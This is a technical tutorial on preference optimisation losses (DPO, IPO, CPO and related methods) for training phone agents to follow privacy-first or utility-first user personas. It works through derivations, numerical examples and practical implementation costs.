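# DPO, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO for aligning agents to user personas

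## Personas, trajectories and preference pairs

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons between outputs. Each training example contains an input, a better output and a worse one, and training shifts the model's probabilities towards the better output. Five such methods are Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO). They differ in their loss, the quantity that training minimises. Researchers built them for text such as chatbot replies and translations. An agent that operates a phone also produces text, but its text is a series of actions, and two users may want it to do the same task differently.

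### One task, two ways of doing it

*Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of opening a YouTube link in the Edge browser. A privacy-first user would want the agent to open an incognito window, refuse tracking and clear the browsing traces afterwards, while a utility-first user would want it to open the browser, enter the address and stop. A persona is a description of how a given user wants the agent to work, supplied to the agent as part of its input. A trajectory is the sequence of actions the agent takes on one task, and each action is a step.

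Lin and colleagues based their two personas on Westin's classification of privacy attitudes, which they reduced to two poles to keep the study controlled. Real users are less consistent, and the same person may well be strict about payments but careless about videos.

Both trajectories open the link, so a test of success cannot tell them apart. *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is a test environment of 116 phone tasks that shows how such tests usually work. When the agent has finished, code inspects the device's state. For a calendar task it looks for the event in the calendar, and for "turn on WiFi and open an app" it gives half the credit for each. By design, the agent's route does not affect the score. Earlier evaluations mostly compared an agent's steps with a human demonstration, which Rawles and colleagues considered misleading because an agent can solve a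 task in several ways. A similar test for the browser task would check whether Edge had opened the page, and both trajectories would pass.

Training on that signal alone doesn't teach the agent to prefer either trajectory. Adding a penalty for extra steps makes things worse for the privacy-first user, because the utility-first trajectory is shorter and would then score higher for every user. Extra checks for incognito mode and cleared history would work, but a developer would have to write them again for each task and each persona, while a comparison between two trajectories needs only the trajectories and a label.

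Recent benchmarks suggest that operating a phone well and acting on the user's preferences are separate skills. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 130 incomplete requests, such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The agents had a history of the user's past activity and could ask questions. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the required operations but only 69.4% of those for choosing what the user would want. It met every criterion on 47.7% of tasks, but this figure is less comparable with the 91.6% because a single missed criterion fails the whole task. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop on Android. Agents that did well on explicit tasks fell below 50% when the instruction was vague and they had to work out the user's preferences or judge whether to step in at all. For Claude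 Sonnet 4.6, 93.8% of the errors on personalised tasks came from poor clarification or from only partly following the preference.

These results apply only partly to the browser example. In both benchmarks, the agent has to find out what the user wants, and booking the wrong restaurant is arguably just a wrong result. In the browser example, the persona is in the input and either result is fine, so the remaining question is whether the agent acts on a preference it already has.

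### From a persona to a preference pair

Lin and colleagues write the agent's input as x = (g, o, h, p), where g is the task goal, o the current screen, h a limited history of the interaction so far, and p the persona. A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, here two trajectories. The one that suits the persona better is marked chosen and the other rejected. With the privacy-first persona, the incognito trajectory is chosen and the direct one rejected, and with the utility-first persona the labels are swapped. Lin and colleagues assume that both trajectories complete the task, so the labels reflect fit with the persona rather than competence. They collected such pairs of trajectories by hand in their Privacy Preference Dataset.

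If the incognito trajectory were always the chosen one, a model could lower its loss by becoming more cautious in general, without using the persona. When the same two trajectories also appear with the chosen and rejected labels swapped, only the persona predicts which one is chosen.

There is some evidence from text that models can learn this. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, Gallego (2025) had a stronger model write two responses to the same request in contrasting styles, such as one fragmented and absurd and one strictly conventional. Each pair became two training examples, with the system prompt (the standing instruction placed before the request) determining which response was chosen. After DPO-style training on 900 examples, a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model matched the requested level of a style 83% of the time, up from 60%, as judged by another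 model. Four other models also improved. The test used the same set of style instructions as the training data, so it shows that a model can learn to switch between instructions it was trained on, but not whether it would follow new ones. The comparison was with models that lacked this training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from swapping the chosen response and how much from extra practice with these styles.

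When the persona is missing from the model's input, standard preference learning merges conflicting preferences into a single ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's preferences but is missing from the input. The ranking follows the Borda count, which scores each option by the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives.

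Suppose there are two trajectories, 80% of the comparisons come from utility-first users, and the input does not mention who the users are. The fitted probability that the direct trajectory is better is then 0.8, so it ranks first for every user, including the 20% who prefer the other one. If the two groups are equally large, their labels cancel and the fitted probability is 0.5. Including the persona p in the input x removes this problem to the extent that the persona captures what the users disagree about.

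### The probability of a trajectory

All five objectives work on the probability that a model gives to an output. The model in training is called the policy, written π, and it is best thought of as a probability distribution over outputs y given an input x. A language model does not produce an output in one go. It writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a single character, and each token's probability depends on the input and on the tokens before it. As Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, set out, the probability of the whole output is the product of these token probabilities:

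π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

For a trajectory the tokens spell out actions, such as "tap the search bar". Products of many numbers below 1 become tiny, so in practice one takes the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

This sum is the log-probability of the output. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 have a joint probability of 1/16 and a log-probability of about −2.77. No term in the sum can be positive, so every extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. This makes log-probabilities awkward to compare when one persona calls for more steps than the other.

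Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to use these quantities. It trains the model to imitate given outputs by minimizing −log π(y | x). SFT on trajectories recorded from people teaches an agent to read screens and write valid actions. With the persona in the input, it can also teach some of the difference between users. But SFT never trains the model to avoid the direct trajectory for a privacy-first user, and much of its training signal comes from steps that both users share.

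A preference pair supplies the missing contrast. If both trajectories start by launching Edge in the same words, those opening tokens add the same amount to both log-probabilities and cancel in the difference between them. That difference depends only on the tokens from the point where the trajectories diverge onward. The usual practice is to run SFT first and then train on pairs. A frozen copy of the model, usually the one after SFT, can then serve as the reference model for measuring how the policy's probabilities have changed.

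The following invented numbers let the reader follow one pair through all five losses. The persona in the input is privacy-first.

| Trajectory | Tokens | Log-probability under the reference model | Log-probability under the policy in training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (privacy-first) | 60 | −48 | −45 | +3 |
| Rejected (utility-first) | 40 | −28 | −30 | −2 |

At the start, the reference model assigns the rejected trajectory a total log-probability 20 points higher than the chosen one, mostly because the chosen trajectory is longer. The average log-probability per token is −0.8 for the chosen trajectory and −0.7 for the rejected one. The chosen trajectory's 20 additional tokens therefore account for 16 of the 20 points, and the rejected trajectory's slightly more predictable tokens account for the other 4.

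Training has moved both totals in the desired direction. The rise of 3 in log-probability makes the chosen trajectory about 20 times as probable as before (e³ ≈ 20), and the fall of 2 cuts the rejected trajectory's probability to roughly a seventh. The rejected trajectory is still more probable under the policy, by 15 in log-probability. Whether this counts as success depends on the objective.

### From scores to preferences

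To learn from a label such as "A is better than B", a method needs a rule that connects labels with numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which also serves to rank chess players from their results. It gives each output a score r and assumes that people prefer the first output to the second with probability

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r₁) leaves 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), which is the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) applied to the difference between the scores. The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. The probability depends only on the difference, so it stays the same if the same constant is added to both scores.

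The margin is the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score. Fitting the scores to a set of labels means making the observed labels as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of −log σ(margin) over the pairs. This loss is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, so a pair that the scores put in the wrong order has a much larger loss than a pair in the right order. Widening a positive margin always lowers the loss further, but the reduction soon becomes small.

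The Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are somewhat noisy. People choose the better output more often than not, and their choices are less consistent when the scores are closer. Pairs built from personas match this assumption only loosely. Annotators who play the privacy-first role under fixed rules choose the incognito trajectory every time, but the model assigns a choice a probability of 1 only if the margin between the scores is infinite.

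Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes it in three stages. Developers first run SFT, then fit a separate reward model to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, and finally train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is only accurate on outputs like those it was fitted to, so an unconstrained policy can drift toward outputs whose scores mean little. It can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

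The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)).

The divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over outputs drawn from P. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between the two browser trajectories and the policy puts 0.9 on one of them, the divergence of the policy from the reference is about 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence is not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions. Drift also matters for a phone agent because it learned to write valid actions during SFT, and training on pairs can damage that ability.

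### Where the five objectives differ

The methods score outputs differently, so the same policy can appear to rank a pair correctly under one method and badly wrong under another. CPO uses the log-probability itself, which gives the pair in the browser example a margin of −15 before any scaling. DPO and IPO use the change in log-probability from the reference model, which gives the same pair a margin of +5. ORPO and SimPO start from the average log-probability per token, so length does not affect the score in the same way.

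Most of the five methods follow the Bradley-Terry model and pass the margin through −log σ, so the loss from this term always falls as the margin widens. IPO sets a target margin and penalises the squared distance from it, whether the margin is too small or too large. SimPO keeps the sigmoid but sets an amount by which the chosen output should lead the rejected one.

In DPO and IPO, the reference model in the loss keeps the policy from drifting, without a separate KL penalty. CPO and ORPO drop the reference model and instead add a term that keeps raising the probability of the chosen output, much as SFT does. SimPO's loss has neither a reference model nor such a term.

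## DPO and IPO: objectives that use a reference model

Like RLHF, DPO aims for a high reward without too much drift from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues built DPO on a known formula for the best policy under a given reward. Solving that formula for the reward expresses the reward in terms of the policy, so preference pairs can train the policy directly, without fitting a separate reward model.

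### Deriving the DPO loss

Let r(x, y) be the reward for output y given input x. RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E is the average over outputs that the policy itself produces, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a positive number that sets the price of drifting away from it. The KL divergence is also an average over the policy's outputs, so both terms fit under one E:

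E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

Pulling out −β and moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β E[log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))].

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values don't sum to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β), solves the problem. The result is a proper distribution,

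π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

and the objective becomes −β KL(π ‖ π*) + β log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x). The first term reaches its maximum of 0 only when π equals π*, so the best policy is π*.

The best policy is therefore the reference model with every output reweighted by its reward, and β controls how strongly. In the browser example, the privacy-first trajectory's log-probability under the reference model is 20 lower than the utility-first trajectory's. For the two to be equally likely under π*, the privacy-first trajectory's reward must be higher by 2 if β = 0.1, or by 20 if β = 1.

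Computing π* is impractical because Z(x) is a sum over every output the model could possibly write. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Both outputs of a preference pair have the same input x, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels in the difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. The last step is to put the policy in training in the place of π* and fit it to the labels. With y⁺ for the chosen output and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss for a pair is

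L_DPO = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x))]).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, with β times the change in log-probability as the score. With β = 0.1, the example pair's margin of 5 scales to 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.474. At the start of training, when the policy equalled the reference model, the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.693.

Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, restricting rewards to the DPO form loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the input imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and each family of such functions contains a reward that has the DPO form. For persona data, this means that adding the same bonus to every trajectory under the privacy-first persona would change nothing, because only differences between trajectories under the same persona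 count.

In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training. RLHF measures drift on outputs that the policy is currently producing, while the DPO loss contains only the outputs in the dataset. If the dataset has two trajectories for an input, the loss doesn't directly depend on the probability of any other trajectory. The survey also cites a theoretical result that methods such as DPO and IPO need training data covering the outputs of every possible policy to be sure of reaching the best one, whereas online reinforcement learning, which generates new outputs during training, needs to cover only those of the best policy. A dataset of two hand-made trajectories per task and persona is far from full coverage.

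Rafailov and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the preference pairs. For pairs from elsewhere, such as hand-made ones, they recommend first running SFT on the chosen outputs, so that the reference model more closely resembles the source of the pairs. When persona pairs appear in both directions, each trajectory is the chosen output for its matching persona, so this step trains on both.

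### The gradient and its weighting factor

Training changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

−β σ(−βm) [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)],

where m is the margin before scaling. The bracket contains the two directions one would expect: raise the log-probability of the chosen output and lower that of the rejected one. Both get the same coefficient.

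The factor σ(−βm) weights each pair by the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong label. In the example, this weight is σ(−0.5) = 0.378, down from 0.5 at the start. It would be 0.95 at a scaled margin of −3 and 0.05 at +3, so training concentrates on the pairs that the scores still order incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the factor, the model could degenerate. Without it, a pair keeps the same weight even after the scores order it correctly, and because a log-probability has no lower bound, training can keep lowering that of the rejected output indefinitely.

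"Wrong" here refers to changes from the reference model. Every pair starts with a margin of 0 and a factor of 0.5, even if the reference model already strongly favours the chosen output. In the example, the reference model favours the rejected trajectory by 20, but DPO gives the pair no extra weight for that. The policy would need a margin of 20 to make the two trajectories equally probable. With β = 0.1, the factor at that margin is still 0.12, so the pair continues to affect training. With β = 0.5, the factor is below 0.0001, and training on this pair has practically stopped well before the trajectories become equally probable.

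This is less of a problem for an agent than it sounds, because most of the gap of 20 comes from the length of the chosen trajectory, while the user notices the action the agent takes where the two routes diverge. Suppose the reference model opens an incognito window there with probability 0.2 and goes straight to the address bar with probability 0.8. If the whole margin of 5 came from this one action, the odds would change from 1:4 to about 37:1, and the agent would open the incognito window 97% of the time. But the loss doesn't determine where in the trajectory the change happens, so the same margin could come from many small changes in wording that make no difference to the user.

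### When both probabilities fall

The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. Suppose the chosen trajectory's log-probability had fallen by 5 and the rejected one's by 10, instead of rising by 3 and falling by 2. The margin would still be 5 and the loss still 0.474, but the chosen trajectory would now be about 150 times less probable than under the reference model. The lost probability would go to other outputs, which the loss has no term for.

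In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the chosen outputs falls as the preference loss falls. They call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Several earlier explanations for the fall in the preferred response's probability involved complications such as long outputs, many training examples or limited model capacity. Razin and colleagues therefore used a very simple setting, in which a model said with a single token whether it agreed with a statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran DPO on a single statement. The probability of the preferred token fell in every combination of model and tokens. With "Yes" preferred to "No", Llama-3-8B's probability for "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but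 variants such as "yes" gained, which is harmless. With "No" preferred to "Never", the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model's probability for "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results.

This happens because of how a language model scores possible next tokens. The model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden vector, and scores each token by how well its vector lines up with the hidden vector. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. Because the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, most of what their vectors have in common cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with "No".

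In an invented example with one-number vectors, "Yes" is +1, "No" is −1 and "Never" is −2. The label prefers "No" to "Never", and the difference between them is +1, so training increases the hidden value. If the hidden value rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2, the score of "No" falls by 1 and the score of "Yes" rises by 1. "No" gains 1 on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains 2 on "No" and 3 on "Never".

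For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of which pairs are at risk, the centered hidden embedding similarity or CHES score:

CHES(y⁺, y⁻) = ⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖².

H⁺ and H⁻ are the sums of the hidden vectors over all tokens of the chosen and the rejected output, respectively. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. Two identical outputs score 0, and dissimilar outputs of similar length generally score below 0. A higher score predicts more displacement.

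They tested the prediction with DPO on sets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, each taken from a different part of the ranking by CHES score. Ranking the sets by score matched ranking them by displacement exactly. In the sets with low scores, the chosen outputs became more probable. Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one output into the other, did not predict displacement.

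The most worrying result is that DPO can weaken refusals even when it is meant to strengthen them. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each model write two responses per request, and ran DPO with refusals preferred to compliance. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so the label only ranked one refusal above another. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out requests were similar. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drops.

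Adding an SFT term to the loss prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. This filter is hard to apply to a small dataset because it discards most of the data.

Razin and colleagues take DPO's success in improving many chat models as a sign that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following. The current edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the guide to DPO in the open-source training library TRL, treats part of the effect as normal. According to the guide, DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected outputs less probable rather than making chosen ones more probable. Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to the limits of a fixed dataset. Having the model write its own training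 pairs is evidently not enough to prevent it, because displacement still occurred in the refusal experiment, which used such pairs.

### Why persona pairs may be at risk

Preference pairs built from personas resemble the two refusals more than a pair of one refusal and one harmful answer. Both trajectories finish the task and share most of their steps. A shared opening cancels out of the margin, so DPO doesn't directly reinforce those steps. Later shared steps, such as typing the web address, follow different histories, so they cancel only in part. The hidden vectors at these steps are probably similar, which would raise the CHES score.

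Shared text alone, measured by edit distance, didn't predict displacement in chat data, so one would have to compute the CHES scores of persona pairs to know whether they are likely to cause it.

Response length also affects the score, and the effect differs between the two personas. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often have a rejected output that is longer than the chosen one. As an extreme case, suppose all hidden vectors in the browser example were the same unit vector. The privacy-first pair, with 60 chosen and 40 rejected tokens, would score 60 × 40 − 60² = −1,200. With the labels swapped for the utility-first persona, the pair would score 40 × 60 − 40² = +800. Real hidden vectors vary much more, but the direction of the difference suggests that the utility-first examples are riskier.

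Swapping the labels may add to the problem. Razin and colleagues show theoretically that a chosen output loses more probability when it is also the rejected output for another input. A dataset with both personas deliberately makes every trajectory chosen for one persona and rejected for the other, with inputs that differ only in the persona. How much the examples interfere should depend on how clearly the model separates the two personas internally, which the experiments on statements and refusals don't test.

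For a phone agent, the probability could move to a harmless paraphrase of the same action. It could also move to an action that is invalid or suits neither persona, and the agent would then fail at a task it could do before training.

### Labels without noise

Azar and colleagues, who proposed IPO, objected to a different property of DPO. Suppose several people compare the two browser trajectories, and a share q of them prefers the incognito one. The DPO loss averaged over their labels is lowest when

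βm = log(q / (1 − q)).

With q = 0.8, the best scaled margin is 1.39. The unscaled margin is 13.9 for β = 0.1 and 1.39 for β = 1, so a higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. As q approaches 1, the best margin grows without limit. At q = 1 it is infinite for every β, so the constraint has no effect on the margin that training moves toward.

Persona pairs with rule-based labels are one such case, but the problem also affects most preference datasets. They contain only one label per pair, so the loss is the same whether the preference was narrow or unanimous, and whether the annotator was hesitant or certain.

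The log-probability of the chosen trajectory can't rise above 0, so an infinite margin means that the probability of the rejected trajectory goes to zero. Driving it towards zero can damage the agent's other behaviour, even for a privacy-first user who may well want the agent never to take the direct route. The same parameters produce all of the agent's behaviour, and the direct route consists of ordinary actions that the agent needs elsewhere. The reference model is supposed to limit this damage.

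In practice, training stops long before the margin is infinite, because the weighting factor shrinks as the margin grows and developers typically go through the data only a few times. β still affects how far the policy moves in that time, but by this argument the number of training steps and the learning rate, rather than the KL constraint, ultimately determine the distance. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, Azar and colleagues demonstrated the overfitting in a synthetic bandit problem, a choice among a fixed set of options with no language model involved. The result supports the mathematics but is weak evidence of how much the effect harms a large model in a short training run.

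### IPO's target margin

Azar and colleagues traced the infinite margin to an assumption in the objective itself. They wrote preference learning in a more general form, which maximises

E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y′ | x))] − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The output y comes from the policy, y′ comes from a fixed source of comparison outputs, and τ has the same role as β. Ψ is any non-decreasing function, and it determines how much a given probability of winning is worth. If Ψ is the logit function, Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)), and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as DPO's. Going from a 50% to a 90% chance of winning then raises Ψ by 2.2, going from 90% to 99% raises it by another 2.4, and the final step to 100% raises it infinitely, which no finite penalty can outweigh. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* makes a similar point, saying that the logit amplifies nearly certain preferences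 and thereby weakens the KL term.

IPO uses the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, so raising the win probability from 99% to 100% increases Ψ by 0.01. It also doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model, because its objective uses the win probability directly instead of an underlying score.

IPO's optimum can be derived in the same way as DPO's, with the average probability of winning in place of the reward. Suppose each output is compared with an opponent drawn with equal probability from the two browser trajectories, and the incognito trajectory always beats the direct one. Counting a comparison with itself as a coin toss, the incognito trajectory wins 75% of the time and the direct trajectory wins 25%. The margin in the best policy is the difference, 0.5, divided by τ, or 1/(2τ).

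*Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) gives the loss that follows for a dataset of labelled pairs. When the chosen output comes first in the formula, it reduces to

L_IPO = (m − 1/(2τ))²,

with the same unscaled margin m as in DPO. If annotators disagree, some pairs pull towards +1/(2τ) and others towards −1/(2τ), and the best margin is the average of these targets. The table shows where the two objectives are heading for the browser pair at different levels of agreement.

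| Share of labels favouring the incognito trajectory | Best margin, DPO with β = 0.1 | Best margin, DPO with β = 1 | Best margin, IPO with τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite | 5 |

The example pair's margin of 5 equals the IPO target for τ = 0.1, so its IPO loss is 0 and it contributes no gradient. DPO still increases the margin, with a factor of 0.378. If training on other pairs raised the margin to 8, the IPO loss would be 9 and the next IPO update would reduce the margin. DPO would continue to increase it, with a factor of 0.31.

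Label smoothing is a smaller fix that keeps DPO's logistic loss. It treats every label as having some chance of being wrong. If that chance is 10%, a pair whose label is certain is treated like one in the 90% row of the table, and the best margin at β = 0.1 is 22 instead of infinity. This also restores the influence of β, but it assumes noise that rule-based persona labels don't have.

One weakness of IPO is that its target is the same for every pair, regardless of how long the trajectories are or how far apart the reference model puts them. Another is that its loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability, so a chosen trajectory that loses 5 and a rejected one that loses 10 are also exactly on target. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* notes that IPO keeps the ratio of the two probabilities close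 to the reference model's ratio, but not the probabilities themselves. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that displacement also occurs with IPO.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

A value of τ copied from one project to another may not have the same effect, because software can compute m differently. In the formula above, m is a difference between sums over all tokens. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* stated that TRL's version of IPO averages over the tokens of each output, while DPO sums over them. The current edition omits that sentence and doesn't say whether IPO averages or sums, so users need to check the code of their installed version.

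Averaged over tokens, the log-probability of the chosen trajectory in the example has risen from −0.80 to −0.75, and that of the rejected one has fallen from −0.70 to −0.75. The margin is therefore 0.10 instead of 5. With τ = 0.1 the target is still 5, so a pair that was on target now has a loss of 24, almost as high as at the start of training. The pair would be on target again only if τ were 5.

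A target of 5 per token is also very hard to reach. The chosen trajectory can gain at most another 0.75 per token, because no probability can exceed 1. That would bring its total gain over the reference model to 0.8. The remaining 4.2 would have to come from making the rejected trajectory's tokens about 67 times less probable, on average, than under the reference model. With averaging, τ = 0.1 therefore barely constrains the policy, although the same value constrains it fairly tightly with sums.

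Notation is another source of confusion. TRL calls IPO's τ "beta" and sets it to 0.1 by default, which gives a target of 5. Raheja and Pochhi instead write the loss as (βm − 1)², which has a target of m = 1/β, or 10 when β = 0.1. The two targets match only if β is twice τ. A comparison between DPO and IPO at "beta 0.1" can therefore involve quite different amounts of regularisation, and a poor result for IPO may only reflect an unsuitable target.

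### What the reference model costs

Both losses need the log-probability of each output under the reference model. The simplest way to get it is to keep a frozen copy of the model in memory. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up about 6 GB in 16-bit precision, at two bytes per parameter. The copy needs no gradients, so it takes much less memory than the model in training, but the extra 6 GB can make the run too large for a single graphics card.

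Running the copy also takes time, because it has to process the chosen and the rejected output of every pair. By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as long as the forward pass. The policy needs both passes and the reference model needs only the forward pass, so the reference model adds about a third to the computation. For phone agents, the inputs include the screen contents at every step, so each pass takes a lot of computation for both models.

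The trainer can avoid this by computing the reference log-probabilities before training. The reference model and the dataset don't change, so a single pass yields two numbers per pair. The trainer can store these and remove the reference model from memory. TRL offers this as an option. Precomputing doesn't work for streaming data or for variants of DPO that update the reference model every few hundred steps.

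Another way to avoid storing a second copy of the model is to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. Switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the original model, so one copy in memory can serve as both. The log-probabilities still require the extra passes, but the 6 GB are no longer needed.

This only works directly if the original model is the right reference. If the developers also used an adapter for SFT, switching off all adapters would return the model from before SFT, which may be unable to write valid actions. They can instead merge the SFT adapter into the original weights and train a new one on top, or load the SFT adapter twice, train one copy and keep the other as the reference. The second copy adds little memory because adapters are small. The older Hugging Face guide recommends this second option for models with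 compressed weights, because merging requires decompressing them first and then either compressing them again or accepting higher memory use.

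## CPO and ORPO: a likelihood term in place of the reference model

Precomputed probabilities and adapters reduce the overhead of the reference model, but DPO and IPO still need one. CPO and ORPO compute their losses from the policy alone. Both add a likelihood term, −log π(y⁺ | x), which is the SFT loss on the chosen output. CPO was designed to stop a translation model from producing good translations with small flaws, while ORPO was designed to merge SFT and preference training into one run.

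### CPO's uniform reference

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, started from the DPO loss and replaced the reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every output the same probability. The two reference terms are then equal and cancel, which leaves

L_prefer = −log σ(β [log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)]).

In the browser example, the margin is −45 − (−30) = −15. With β = 0.1 it scales to −1.5, and the loss is 1.70, down from 2.13 at the start of training. The pair is already correctly ordered under DPO, but its CPO margin is still well below zero because no reference model offsets the longer trajectory's lower total log-probability.

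"Uniform" here means that every whole output has the same probability, whatever its length. A model that picked each token at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would also be uniform, but its log-probability would drop by 11.5 with every token. The 20 extra tokens of the chosen trajectory would then raise the margin by about 230, to +215. Neither version corrects sensibly for length, but the reference terms cancel only in the one that Xu and colleagues chose.

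A uniform reference also turns the penalty on drift into entropy regularisation, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, as Alfano, Sapora and colleagues (2024) point out in *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization*. In DPO's formula for the best policy, a valid phone action and a string of random characters then start with the same weight, and only the reward separates them. Comparing two valid trajectories gives no information about random characters, so the preference loss needs something else to preserve the agent's ability to write valid actions.

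### The bound on the DPO loss

Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with a theorem that L_prefer is, up to a constant, an upper bound on a DPO loss. The reference in that DPO loss is an ideal policy π_w that already matches the distribution of the chosen outputs, not the SFT model. In the proof, they take this to mean that π_w(y⁺ | x) = 1 for every pair, while π_w(y⁻ | x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

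Let a = π(y⁺ | x)^β, b = π(y⁻ | x)^β and c = π_w(y⁻ | x)^β. The DPO loss for one pair is then

−log(ac / (ac + b)) = −log a − log c + log(ac + b).

The policy does not affect c, so adding the constant log c removes the middle term without changing training. This leaves −log a + log(ac + b). Because c is at most 1, this is never larger than −log a + log(a + b), which is L_prefer.

The algebra is correct, but its assumption makes the constant log c minus infinity. Probabilities sum to 1, so a policy that gives the chosen output a probability of 1 must give the rejected one 0, which makes c 0. If c approaches 0 instead, the remaining loss approaches log b − log a, or −β times the margin. For the example pair this is 1.5, which is indeed below 1.70. But this loss falls in proportion to the margin without limit, and it lacks the weighting factor that Rafailov and colleagues needed to keep their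 model from degenerating. The theorem therefore relates CPO to a version of DPO that few people would want to train with.

*InPars+* (2025) applied CPO, which had been used for translation, to synthetic data for search systems. It also presents CPO as minimising an upper bound on the DPO loss. This bound is a useful motivation, but the evidence for CPO comes from its results.

### CPO's likelihood term

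To keep the policy close to the chosen data, Xu and colleagues add the constraint that the divergence KL(π_w ‖ π) on the chosen outputs must stay small. They turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight of 1. Since they assume that π_w gives each chosen output a probability of 1, the divergence reduces to −log π(y⁺ | x), and the full loss is

L_CPO = L_prefer − log π(y⁺ | x).

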